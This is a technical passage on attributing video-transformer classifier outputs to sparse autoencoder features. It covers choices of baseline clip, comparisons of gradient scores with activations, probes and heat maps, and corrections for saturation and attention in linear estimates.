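Multiplying the result by the logit's sensitivity to feature $j$ converts it to logit units. Suppose a class-token feature for rightward motion raises the logit by 0.5 per unit. A hand feature at one patch has an activation of 4, and each unit of it raises the class-token feature by 0.05. The hand feature then contributes 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 to the class-token feature. Through that feature it contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the logit, and it may contribute more through other features.

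Gu and colleagues rank patch features by summing $|s_{k,p}|$ over the patches with the largest gradients, taking enough patches to cover 80% of the total gradient norm. To test the ranking, they shifted the patch tokens along the chosen features' decoder directions and measured the response of the class-token feature. The average response was 7.70 for top-ranked features, 0.23 for random active ones and 0.01 for bottom-ranked ones. Part of this gap arises because top-ranked features are usually more active and so received larger shifts. The responses still differed widely relative to the size of the shift, at 1.94%, 0.20% and 0.02%.

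They also tried ranking by sensitivity alone, but 96% of the 128 features this selected were inactive at every patch under study. Those features could have affected the target if they had been present in the image.

In another of their comparisons, editing along the raw gradient raised the target feature by 342.5 at one setting, while an edit of the same size built from 256 patch features raised it by 99.8. The researchers then decoded the edited tokens from each method into an image and ran it through the network. The raw-gradient edit now lowered the target by 18.5, but the feature-based edit still raised it by 33.9. A large effect inside the network may therefore come from a change that no ordinary picture would produce.

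For TimeSformer, the same procedure would link class-token features after the last block to patch features at layer 10. This would need a new SAE, because Li and colleagues trained theirs on all tokens together, and only one training token in 1,569 was a class token. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to train separate SAEs for class and patch tokens. It found that in the image model CLIP, class tokens use more of the dictionary in deeper layers, whereas patch tokens use less.

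### Linking features across all the layers

The residual replacement model repeats this step from the last layer to the first. It replaces the running total that tokens carry between blocks, often called the residual stream, with SAE features at every layer. For a feature with activation $u$ and a feature in the next layer with activation $d$, the strength of the link is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

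where $u'$ is the median of $u$ over the dataset and $m$ is the class's logit minus the average logit of all classes. The formula has the same two slopes as the hand example, with a median in place of zero as the baseline.

The search starts with the features in the last layer that matter most to the class. In each layer below, it keeps the features most strongly linked to those already chosen. The researchers measured how much of the class's score the chosen features reproduced on their own, averaged over different numbers of features. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, features from a standard vision transformer reproduced 64.9% of the score when chosen by their overall effect and 74.2% when chosen by these links. Correcting for noise in the gradients raised the figure to 94.1%.

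The model's feature for the class "freight car" had links from features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti often appears in photographs of freight cars, but it isn't part of what makes something a freight car. When the researchers ablated misleading features of this kind in seven classes, accuracy hardly changed, falling from 84.9% to 84.8%. The model became better at separating real members of a class from images that contained only the misleading cue. Its score for this rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

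The method is fast because it averages each feature over all tokens, which cuts the computation by a factor of about 200, to a few seconds per image. The same average over a video would discard timing. A hand moving from left to right could produce the same feature averages as one moving from right to left. A video version could average over space but keep the time steps separate. With eight time steps, it would need up to eight times as many backward passes.

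### Adding scores over space, time and clips

Write $c_{i,p,t}$ for the contribution of feature $i$ at position $p$ and time step $t$. All three models have eight time steps in Li and colleagues' experiments, because TimeSformer, whose tokens cover one frame instead of two, receives every second frame of the 16-frame clip. Adding over positions gives a time course:

$$C_i(t) = \sum_p c_{i,p,t}$$

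Imagine a feature for a hand on the left side of the picture, in a clip of someone pushing a cup from left to right. Early in the clip it supports the correct class, since that is where the hand should start. Late in the clip it counts against it. Say that it scores +0.3 in each of the first four time steps and −0.3 in each of the last four. The signed total is

$$\sum_t C_i(t) = 4(0.3) + 4(-0.3) = 0$$

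and the absolute total is

$$\sum_t |C_i(t)| = 8(0.3) = 2.4$$

The signed total estimates how much the logit would change if the feature were removed from the whole clip, and here that estimate is zero. Removing the feature from only the first half should lower the logit by 1.2, and removing it from only the second half should raise the logit by 1.2.

The absolute total adds up the sizes of the feature's effects at the eight time steps, ignoring their direction. It helps find features that a signed ranking would miss, but it does not predict the result of an ablation, because no choice of time steps to ablate would change this logit by 2.4.

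Absolute totals also accumulate noise. Suppose a feature has a meaningless score of +0.002 or −0.002 at each of the 1,568 tokens. Summing the absolute values gives 3.1, which ranks the feature above the hand. If the signs are random, the signed total would typically be only about 0.08 in size.

The result also depends on whether we take absolute values before or after adding over positions. Suppose the hand's +0.3 at each early time step consists of +0.5 at some positions and −0.2 at others, with the signs reversed later. Its absolute total is still 2.4 if we add over positions first, but 5.6 if we take absolute values at each token. Gu and colleagues take absolute values at each token when selecting features, so that opposite effects in different places can't cancel. They then use signed values to decide which way to push each feature.

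Reporting the positive and negative parts separately, here +1.2 and −1.2, would be clearer. Their sum is the signed total, and the positive part minus the negative part is the absolute total. The report should also show the time course, since a feature that alternated between support and opposition could produce the same two numbers. Some alternation can come from the SAE, because features in a TopK dictionary may flicker on and off between frames.

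In the last layer of a classifier that averages its tokens before computing class scores, a feature cannot raise the class score early in the video and lower it later, as in the hand example. The score is equally sensitive to the feature at every token, and the feature's activation is never negative, so all its contributions have the same sign. This pattern can appear only in an earlier layer or with a readout whose gradient varies over time.

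One person may start pushing in the second time step and another in the fifth, so averaging time courses across clips can blur a sharp effect. It is safer to compute the totals within each clip first, or to align the clips by the start of the movement. Within a class, the average signed total shows the typical effect, and the share of clips with a positive total shows how consistent it is. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* warns that two images of the same class may depend on different features, so even these averages can hide variety.

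One video may also have several predictions to combine. Bertasius and colleagues crop each frame in three places and average the three sets of class scores. If the class scores are logits, each crop's attribution scores should be divided by three before they are added together. The crops overlap, so the same patch of table may appear in all three.

### Which comparison to use

The comparison sets the value that the feature's activation moves to. No study appears to have tested reversed, shuffled and matched clips as comparisons for SAE features in a video classifier, so the claims about them below are inferred from how the models work.

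| Comparison | What it isolates | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The feature's presence | Its specific role in this clip with a level it has in almost every clip |
| Dataset average | What is unusual about this clip | This clip's content with the choice of dataset |
| Reversed clip | Dependence on the direction of time | Direction with position in the clip and with the kind of action |
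| Shuffled clip | Dependence on the order of frames | Loss of order with sudden jumps |
| Matched clip with another outcome | Differences between the two outcomes | The outcome with any other difference between the clips |

One feature in Gu and colleagues' results would be a good test of the first two rows. It was the top-ranked patch feature for all three class-token features they examined in detail, and it was active mostly on the background around the object. In one case it scored 79.1, while the next feature scored 24.9. Its average activation over the selected patches was 340, so a modest sensitivity was enough to put it first. If its activation is similar in most images, scoring it against the dataset average would lower its rank considerably. Using the median instead makes no difference for rarer features, because a feature active in fewer than half of the images has a median of zero.

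The reversed clip has an attraction that neither of these has, because it contains exactly the same frames. But there are two ways to match its tokens with the originals. Matching by time compares the first time step of one clip with the first of the other, where the frames differ. Matching by frame compares the first with the last, where the frames are the same. Take a clip in which a hand moves from left to right:

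| | Hand at left edge | Rightward motion |
|---|---|---|
| Original clip, first time step | 4 | 3 |
| Reversed clip, first time step | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed clip, last time step | 4 | 0 |
| Change when matched by time | −4 | −3 |
| Change when matched by frame | 0 | −3 |

Matching by time gives the larger change to a feature that only responds to where the hand is. Li and colleagues point out that an object can't move without changing position, so a position feature can easily be mistaken for a motion feature. Matching by frame removes the pure position feature from the comparison. It doesn't remove features that mark early or late moments in the clip, and it puts an activation from the end of one clip at the start of the other. In VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2, each matched token also contains its two frames in the opposite order.

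Reversing a clip can change the action as well as its direction. In a left-to-right push, the hand is to the left of the cup. When the clip is played backwards, the hand moves left and the cup follows it, which looks more like a pull. A pour or a fall played backwards may not resemble anything in the training data.

A shuffled clip is even stranger because objects jump from place to place. These jumps may activate features that detect sudden change, and some of the resulting scores will reflect the jumps instead of the missing order. Averaging over several shuffles makes the scores depend less on any one order but does not remove the jumps. In models with two-frame tokens, shuffling single frames also destroys the motion inside each token, which can be kept by shuffling the frames in pairs.

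A matched clip is usually the most direct comparison for explaining why a model predicts one class rather than another. Ideally, it shows the same hand pushing the same cup across the same table in the opposite direction. Natural clips rarely match that well, and even a small difference in the cup's position puts it on different tokens. Patching will then appear to remove a cup from one place and add it in another. For classes that differ in left versus right, an experimenter could mirror the original clip and match each token with its mirror image. This keeps the action a push but turns a right hand into a left hand.

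Synthetic clips allow much closer matching. Li and colleagues could vary their ball's starting position independently of its motion. But such simple scenes activate few of the features that matter in natural video. Of the 6,144 features in TimeSformer's last layer, 5,536 were active at least once on natural clips, but only 93 gave a usable result on the ball clips.

### The procedure and the tools

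Together these choices give the following procedure for one clip:

1. Choose the output. For a question about two classes, use the difference between their logits.
2. Backpropagate that output to the last layer and compare the gradients at different tokens. This shows whether the patch tokens still matter and whether their gradients vary.
3. Choose the layer. The last one with nonzero patch gradients suits a first experiment, and an earlier one suits questions about timing.
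4. Train an SAE on activations from that layer, using videos like those under study. To explain class-token features, train another on class tokens.
5. Run the original clip without replacing any activations. Save the activations and gradients at the chosen layer, and encode the activations into features.
6. Choose the comparison. If it is another clip, run that too, and decide how to match its tokens before looking at the scores.
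7. Multiply each feature's sensitivity by its proposed change, and score the reconstruction error in the same way. Store the results by feature, position and time step.
8. Add over positions to get each feature's time course, then calculate its positive, negative and signed totals.
9. If the SAE is on the class token, backpropagate from each leading feature to the patch tokens of an earlier layer.
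10. Make the proposed change to the leading features and rerun the network. Do the same for random active features as a control. A total for the first half of the clip needs an edit to the first half only.

Prisma, built by Joseph and colleagues, supports much of this. It gives more than 75 image and video transformers a common interface for saving and editing activations. Its video models include ViViT and the original V-JEPA. It can train several types of SAE, including L1-penalised and TopK versions, and insert SAEs at several layers at once. It includes more than 80 trained SAEs, but these are mainly for the image models CLIP and DINO, so most video projects will have to train their own. For VideoMAE, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer, the code that Li and colleagues released is a closer starting point because it reproduces their main experiments on those models.

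## How gradient scores differ from activation strength, probe weights and heat maps

The procedure just described ranks features by how much changing each one should change the output. People also rank features by how active they are, by the weight a probe gives them or by what a heat map highlights, and they call the features "important" in every case. These rankings can disagree sharply because they measure different things.

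Activation strength shows when and where a feature is present. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict something, such as the direction of a push, and it shows what an observer could infer from them. A heat map of a feature shows which pixels caused it to activate. The gradient score estimates how the output changes when the feature changes.

The table gives an imagined case of disagreement for each pair of questions, from a classifier that labels clips of people pushing cups.

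| Questions | A case where the answers differ |
|---|---|
| Activation and probe | A table-top feature has an activation of 8 in every clip. Because it never varies, a probe cannot use it to tell left from right. |
| Activation and pixels | A feature is most active on an empty patch of table, but it switches off when someone blanks out the hand. |
| Activation and output | A background feature is strongly active throughout the clip, but the classifier ignores it. |
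| Probe and pixels | A feature predicts "left to right" well. The pixels that activate it belong to a blue tablecloth that happens to appear only in those clips. |
| Probe and output | The hand's shadow always moves with the hand. A probe can read the direction from either feature, but the classifier uses only the hand. |
| Pixels and output | The same pixels activate a hand-shape feature and a hand-motion feature. Only removing the motion feature changes the prediction. |

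### Strong activation, weak influence

In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ranking features by activation with ranking them by gradient in language models. Their method, GradSAE, averages each feature's contribution (activation times sensitivity, as defined earlier) over the input's tokens, while the baseline averages activation alone. The main test used questions about short passages. They kept only the questions Gemma 2 9B Instruct already answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then set the top-ranked features to zero at every token and counted how many answers still matched exactly.

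| Features removed | Accuracy, ranked by activation | Accuracy, ranked by gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing the features ranked lowest by either activation strength or gradient score left accuracy at 98% or more. The gap between the two rankings was wider in later layers. At layer 31, removing the top half of features by activation left 70% of answers intact, compared with 7% when features were ranked by gradient score.

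Part of this gap arises because GradSAE keeps only the features that support the answer, whereas the activation ranking also includes features that count against it. Removing those could help the model. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing the sign of a feature's effect as well as its size.

The two rankings also picked mostly different features, with only 18% in common between their top sets of about 51 each. When Shu and colleagues kept the passage and changed the question, the sets chosen by activation still shared 90% of their features, but those chosen by gradient shared only 50%. We should expect something similar in a video classifier, because a clip produces the same activations whichever class we ask about, while the gradient depends on the class.

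Guo and colleagues give an example in which a larger edit has much less effect than a smaller one. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical screen based on activations and outputs selected 39 features for this task. Removing the first-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. The gradient estimates were close to both results. They predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 in standardised log-probability, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, under a rule that required the gradient-selected features to do better, so it does not show how common the problem is.

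### Features that describe and features that steer

Activation strength is also a poor guide for steering, or amplifying a feature to push the output towards some concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that capture patterns in the input from features that predictably affect the output. They first project each feature's decoder direction onto the language model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it most promotes.

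A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. Its output score is how much more probable a token from the list becomes when the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature amplified. It therefore comes from a real and rather large intervention and involves no gradient.

They computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and few features scored highly on both. Input scores were high and output scores close to zero in the first half of each network, and the pattern reversed in the last third. One feature from layer 8 was most active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing a phrase that began with "primary". A feature from layer 22 had an input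 score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only features scoring at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a short generated text rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. They also report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, but over results published by the benchmark's creators. Compared with using their own unfiltered features, filtering raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking the model in the prompt scored above 1.07 at both layers.

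Shu and colleagues tried a harder form of steering with gradient scores. They removed the top features for one question and inserted those from another question about the same passage, to try to make the model answer the second question instead. At best, this worked for 8.0% of examples, compared with 4.6% for features chosen by activation. So a feature whose removal breaks an answer may be of little use for producing a different one.

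These experiments all used language models, and the input and output scores depend on a vocabulary, which a video classifier doesn't have. One could instead amplify a feature on a set of neutral clips and measure the change in each class's logit. If the layer pattern carries over, many features in the early layers of a video classifier will describe the clip well but have little effect on the logits when changed one at a time.

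### What a probe can and cannot tell us

Probe weights look more similar to gradient scores than activations do. A probe with weight vector $w$ has alignment $w \cdot d_i$ with feature $i$, while the feature's sensitivity at token $t$ is $g_t \cdot d_i$. The formulas differ only in the first vector. Training fits $w$ to predict an outcome from activations, whereas $g_t$ comes from differentiating the classifier.

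Guo and colleagues show why this difference matters with a two-coordinate example. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal on every input, and that the network's output is $F = x_2$. A probe that reads only $x_1$ predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. That slope implies that raising $x_1$ will raise the output by the same amount, but raising $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed doesn't change the output.

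More observations of the same kind would not fix this. Consider the family of functions

$$F_t(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The bracket is zero on every input, so all of these functions fit the data, whatever the value of $t$. But raising $x_1$ by one unit changes the output by $t$, which could be any number. Someone who has seen only activations and outputs therefore cannot tell which function the network computes, or even the sign of the effect.

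The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If an intervention moves the activation in a direction that lies partly outside the variation among the observed inputs, functions that give the same outputs on all those inputs can give different outputs after the intervention. This also applies to correlations, differences between class averages and probe weights, since all are calculated from the same observations.

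Sparse features make this situation very common. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11 that shared a task, an answer and a length. The differences among 11 activations span at most ten directions, and typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside those directions. One layer of VideoMAE holds about 1.2 million numbers per clip, but the activations from 1,740 clips can vary along at most 1,739 directions.

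The result assumes that we know little about the function. If we knew that the rest of the network was linear and the activations varied in every direction, a regression on all the activations would recover the slope. We need neither condition if we have access to the network's weights, because backpropagation computes the slope directly.

### Three reasons for the gap

Guo and colleagues also break the gap between probe and gradient into three terms. Write $\Delta$ for the edit that an intervention makes on one input and $\nabla F$ for the gradient there. Let $\bar u$ be the average edit and $\gamma$ the average gradient. The quantity of interest is

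$$\alpha = \text{average of } \Delta \cdot \nabla F$$

which is the attribution score averaged over inputs. Let $\rho$ be the change that the probe implies for the same intervention. One more vector is needed, $v$. The edit changes whatever the probe reads by some amount, and $v$ is the change in the whole layer that normally accompanies a change of that amount. In the two-coordinate example the edit is (1, 0) but $v$ is (1, 1), because $x_2$ normally rises whenever $x_1$ does. Then

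$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{(\rho - v \cdot \gamma)}_{s} + \underbrace{(v \cdot \gamma - \bar u \cdot \gamma)}_{c} - \underbrace{(\alpha - \bar u \cdot \gamma)}_{e}$$

The terms $v \cdot \gamma$ and $\bar u \cdot \gamma$ cancel, so the identity holds for any data.

The Stein residual, $s$, arises when the output curves. A probe fits one straight line across all inputs, whereas the gradient is the slope at each input. Suppose an activation is −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the rest, and the output is its cube. The probe's line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both, so $s$ is 1 − 3 = −2 for a unit edit.

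The omitted-variable term $c$ accounts for the whole gap in the two-coordinate example, where the probe attributes an effect of $x_2$ to $x_1$. It also contributes to the gap when a probe reads one token and the edit changes another. For example, a probe on TimeSformer's class token would imply no change from ablating patch features in the same layer, even if attention later carried those features to the class token.

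The last term, $e$, is the covariance between edit and gradient. It is zero when the edit is the same for every input, as in steering by a fixed amount. But zero ablation makes a larger edit where the feature is more active, and the network may also be more sensitive there. Suppose the activation is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the rest, and the output is $x^2/4$. The fitted slope is 0.5 and the average ablation edit is −1, so the probe implies a change of −0.5. The gradient estimate is 0 for the first half and −2 × 1 = −2 for the second, which averages to −1. The covariance $e$ is therefore −0.5.

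In that last example, though, the probe happens to match the actual effect of ablation. Setting the activation to zero changes the output from 1 to 0 on half the inputs and leaves it unchanged on the rest, an average change of −0.5. The gradient estimate is twice as large because the slope falls as the activation approaches zero. The decomposition explains only how a probe differs from the first-order effect.

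All three terms mattered in real language models. For steering edits, $s$ and $c$ were each about as large as the probe's coefficient. For ablation edits, in 17% to 52% of cases depending on the model, the covariance outweighed the part of the attribution calculated from averages. Anyone averaging scores over video clips should therefore multiply activation by sensitivity within each clip before averaging, because multiplying the two averages would discard the covariance.

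### Predictions compared with real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested which prediction holds in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, completing patterns and doing simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and kept 1,755 others for evaluation. The main selection method, FDFI, selects features whose activations help predict the output, while allowing for dependence between features.

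They then zero-ablated the selected features one at a time and compared the real change with both predictions. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe | Correlation with real change, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 | 0.94 |
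| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 | 0.97 |

The gradient nearly always had the right sign, but its size was less reliable on the two Gemma models. The probe scored worse than chance on sign, partly because of how predictions were scored. The probe uses only the final token, so it predicts zero change for any feature that is inactive there, and a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign.

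In a further analysis, probes that read an average over all positions mostly avoided this problem, and the share of features for which they predicted no change fell from as much as 53% to 2% or less. But the sign of their predictions still differed from the gradient's for 16% to 54% of feature-task pairs. Averaging over tokens would be a natural choice for a video probe, but it leaves these disagreements in sign.

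Steering tests gave a similar result for small changes. The researchers picked the features with the largest probe coefficients and moved each by a quarter of a standard deviation in both directions. The gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly for all 380 feature-task pairs and predicted its size almost exactly. The probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

The gradient became less accurate as the changes grew. When the researchers moved FDFI-selected features by their maximum observed activation, the real response per unit differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half in 4% to 24% of pairs, depending on the model. At five times the maximum activation, this happened in 65% to 74% of pairs because the slope had changed. The gradient was still closer to the real response than the probe was in at least 95% of pairs. Zero ablation avoids such large changes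 because it never moves a feature by more than its current activation, although it may do so at many tokens at once.

The better predictions also led to better choices of features. Guo and colleagues used several methods to select sets of up to ten features, then removed each set on prompts not used for the selection. The FDFI sets came from the separate selection prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient. They had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average advantage included zero. A good observational method may therefore find influential features about as well as the gradient does, even if it can't predict how large their effects will be.

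In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the SAE features most aligned with a probe were mostly not the ones the output was most sensitive to. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then ranked features by alignment with an existing probe that reads truth from the model's activations and, separately, by the output's sensitivity to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

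Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing 54 shared features changed 27%. The advantage of shared features was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features.

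They also tried combining each feature's alignment with its activation, without using the gradient. The top 16 features by this measure changed 17.6% of the answers, nearly three times as many as the top 16 by alignment alone. So part of the problem with raw probe weights is that they don't reflect whether a feature is active. The same caution applies to video studies that choose features for ablation by probe weight.

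*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing features by correlation alone gave suboptimal steering across several tasks and methods. But it reports that features whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well and suggests adding such features to the usual selection. A probe can therefore help find candidates, particularly when the SAE has split one concept into several similar features.

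### Where a feature is active and what activates it

A map of where a feature activates in a clip may not show what caused the activation. Attention mixes information between tokens, so a feature can be active in one place in response to something elsewhere. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this in CLIP, a still-image model, with an SAE at each layer. Their method, CaFE, treats one feature's activation as the output to explain and traces it back to image patches.

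One of their examples is a feature they named "Despair". In one picture it was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but CaFE traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature responded only when the pills appeared with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch might have concluded that the feature represented floors.

Han and colleagues tested their maps by insertion. They began with a blank image, added patches of the original in order of score, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. The area under the curve of activation against patches added is large if the first few patches restore most of the activation. Across the layers, patches ranked by CaFE restored it faster than patches ranked by the feature's own activation. The improvement was modest for features that were active in the same place as their cause.

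The comparison also included several ways of tracing the activation back. AttnLRP, which uses special rules to pass relevance backwards through attention, performed best. It outperformed plain gradients, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's effect by hiding random groups of patches.

Displaced features were a minority, so the activation map was a fair guide to the cause for most features in that model. The researchers inspected 100 features in each layer by hand and found few displaced ones before layer 9, all on the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where examples included features for "three" and "knight in armour". The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

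In video, the cause of an activation may be in a different frame as well as a different part of the picture. An insertion test would also be harder to interpret, because adding small blocks to a blank clip could itself activate motion features, as could shuffling a clip's frames.

Even a correct map of a feature's causes doesn't show whether the classifier uses the feature. For that we need to connect pixels, features and output. If $y$ is the value of one pixel, the chain rule gives

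$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} = \sum_{i,t} (d_i \cdot g_t)\,\frac{\partial f_{i,t}}{\partial y} + \sum_t g_t \cdot \frac{\partial e_t}{\partial y}$$

A simple gradient heat map of the class shows the left side. Each term in the first sum multiplies the feature's effect on the logit by the pixel's effect on the feature. The gradient score for a feature uses the first factor, while CaFE addresses the second. The last sum is the part that passes through the SAE's reconstruction error.

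A class heat map sums each pixel's effects on the logit through all the features, so it can hide features that work against each other. Suppose brightening a pixel on the hand raises a hand-shape feature and a leftward-motion feature by 0.1 each. If the "left to right" logit has a sensitivity of 0.5 to the first and −0.5 to the second, their effects of +0.05 and −0.05 cancel. The heat map is therefore blank at that pixel, even though ablating either feature could change the logit considerably.

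Maps of causes also take more computation than gradient scores, because each feature activation requires its own backward pass. It is therefore more practical to rank the features by gradient score first and trace only the top ones back to the pixels.

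## Errors of the linear estimate and their corrections

Gradient scores are calculated as if the slope were constant, but attention, normalisation and the activation functions in later layers all make it vary. Each does this differently and needs a different correction. Nearly all tests of these corrections have been done on language models.

### Saturation

Suppose a feature with an activation of 6 is the only input to a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The output is 0.998, and because the curve levels off at 1, the slope there is only 0.0025. Gradient times activation therefore gives a contribution of 0.015, but removing the feature lowers the output to 0.5, a change of 0.498. The score is about 34 times too small, so anyone ranking features by it would probably discard this one, even though it is the sigmoid's only input.

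For the reverse edit, the linear estimate is too high instead of too low. The slope at an activation of 0 is 0.25, so the estimated effect of patching the feature up to 6 is 1.5, but the actual change is again 0.498. It is therefore risky to rely on the estimate when patching an inactive feature to a high value, even when the feature's slope is large.

Using a logit as the output avoids the flattening caused by converting logits to probabilities. But flattening also occurs inside the network, in the attention softmax and in the small networks that process each token.

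Early measurements suggested that the resulting errors could be large. In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and real patching effects for the connections between components of a small language model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so the real effects were typically about half as large as estimated. When they gradually moved some of the worst-estimated connections to their patched values, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

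The ranking was more useful than the sizes. On two of three tasks, it was better than ACDC, an automated search that uses real patches, at recovering the circuits (sets of components responsible for a behaviour) that earlier researchers had found by hand. But the ranking was of connections between whole components, and patching one of these is usually a bigger change than removing a single sparse feature.

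### Averaging the slope along the edit

Integrated gradients correct for saturation by replacing the slope at one end of the edit with the average slope over all of it. For a feature with activation $f$ and a baseline $f'$, the score is

$$IG = (f - f')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\bigg|_{f' + \alpha(f - f')}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activation. If nothing else moves, the fundamental theorem of calculus makes this integral equal to $L(f) - L(f')$, the exact effect of the edit. For the sigmoid with a baseline of zero, it is $\sigma(6) - \sigma(0) = 0.498$.

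A computer has to replace the integral with a finite number of gradients. Dividing the path into ten equal intervals and taking the gradient in the middle of each gives 0.498 for the sigmoid. Marks and colleagues also use ten points, but theirs start at the replacement value and stop one step short of the original activation. That spacing gives 0.572 here, because it includes the steepest point and leaves out the flattest. (Their formula as printed adds up the ten gradients without dividing by ten, which would inflate every score equally.)

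Even a single gradient gives a better estimate when it is taken in the middle of the path. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, a study of patching in language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) take the gradient halfway between the original and the replacement state. The estimate is then exact whenever the output is a quadratic function of the edit. For the sigmoid it is 0.271, which is still too low but much closer than 0.015.

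In the language model Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that the plain gradient was accurate for most SAE features and for the reconstruction errors. However, it underestimated the real effects in the first block's MLP and in the early layers of the residual stream. Integrated gradients were significantly more accurate there, so the researchers used them in their main experiments. A video study has the most reason to use integrated gradients if its SAE is in an early layer.

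The ten-step method is practical because all the features in one layer can move together, so ten forward and backward passes through the layers above score the whole layer. The extra compute grows with the number of steps. It also grows with the number of layers that need separate treatment, because features that depend on one another cannot share a path.

But moving the features together changes what the scores mean. Suppose the logit contains the product of a hand feature with activation 2 and a rightward-motion feature with activation 3, so each affects the logit only when the other is active. The product is 6, so removing either feature lowers the logit by 6.

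| | Hand | Rightward motion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each feature alone | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Gradient times activation | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, each feature moving alone | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, both moving together | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The joint path divides the effect of removing both features between them, so each score is half the effect of a single ablation. The plain gradient is exact in this case, so integrating along the joint path, which is meant to improve the estimate, makes it worse. Integrated gradients along a joint path suit questions about a whole layer but can mislead when the test is an ablation of one feature.

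Giving every feature its own path would avoid this problem, but for single ablations it takes more compute than ablating directly, which has no approximation error. A VideoMAE clip has about 63,500 active pairs, so ten steps each would take 635,000 forward and backward passes, while direct ablation would take 63,500 forward passes.

### Saturated attention

In a softmax, if only one token's attention score changes, that token's weight is a sigmoid of its score, so the sigmoid example applies almost directly. A token whose score is 6 above its only competitor's receives 99.8% of the attention. An edit that makes the two scores equal cuts its share to 50%, but the gradient at the original score is nearly zero.

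Kramár and colleagues found this problem in the Pythia language models, where many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys. Their corrected method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. If a patched query changes the weight on token $k$ from $\alpha_k$ to $\alpha'_k$, its estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta = \sum_k (\alpha'_k - \alpha_k)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k}$$

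For a key, the sum also runs over all the queries that attend to it. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. On a prompt about cities and countries, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components in Pythia-12B.

A sparse feature changes both the query and the key of its token but is itself neither, so the correction would need to be adapted. One would add the feature's change to its token, apply the next block's normalisation and its query and key maps, and recompute the attention weights. Each VideoMAE token has about 40 active features, and each would produce a different query and key. The correction might therefore take some 40 times as much compute as the original method, and it would cover only the first attention layer above the SAE. The correction seems most worthwhile for motion features, if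 these influence the prediction by directing attention to particular frames.

### Paths that cancel

A feature can affect the logit directly through the readout and indirectly through later blocks that respond to it. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect adds 1.00 to the logit and the indirect effect subtracts 0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

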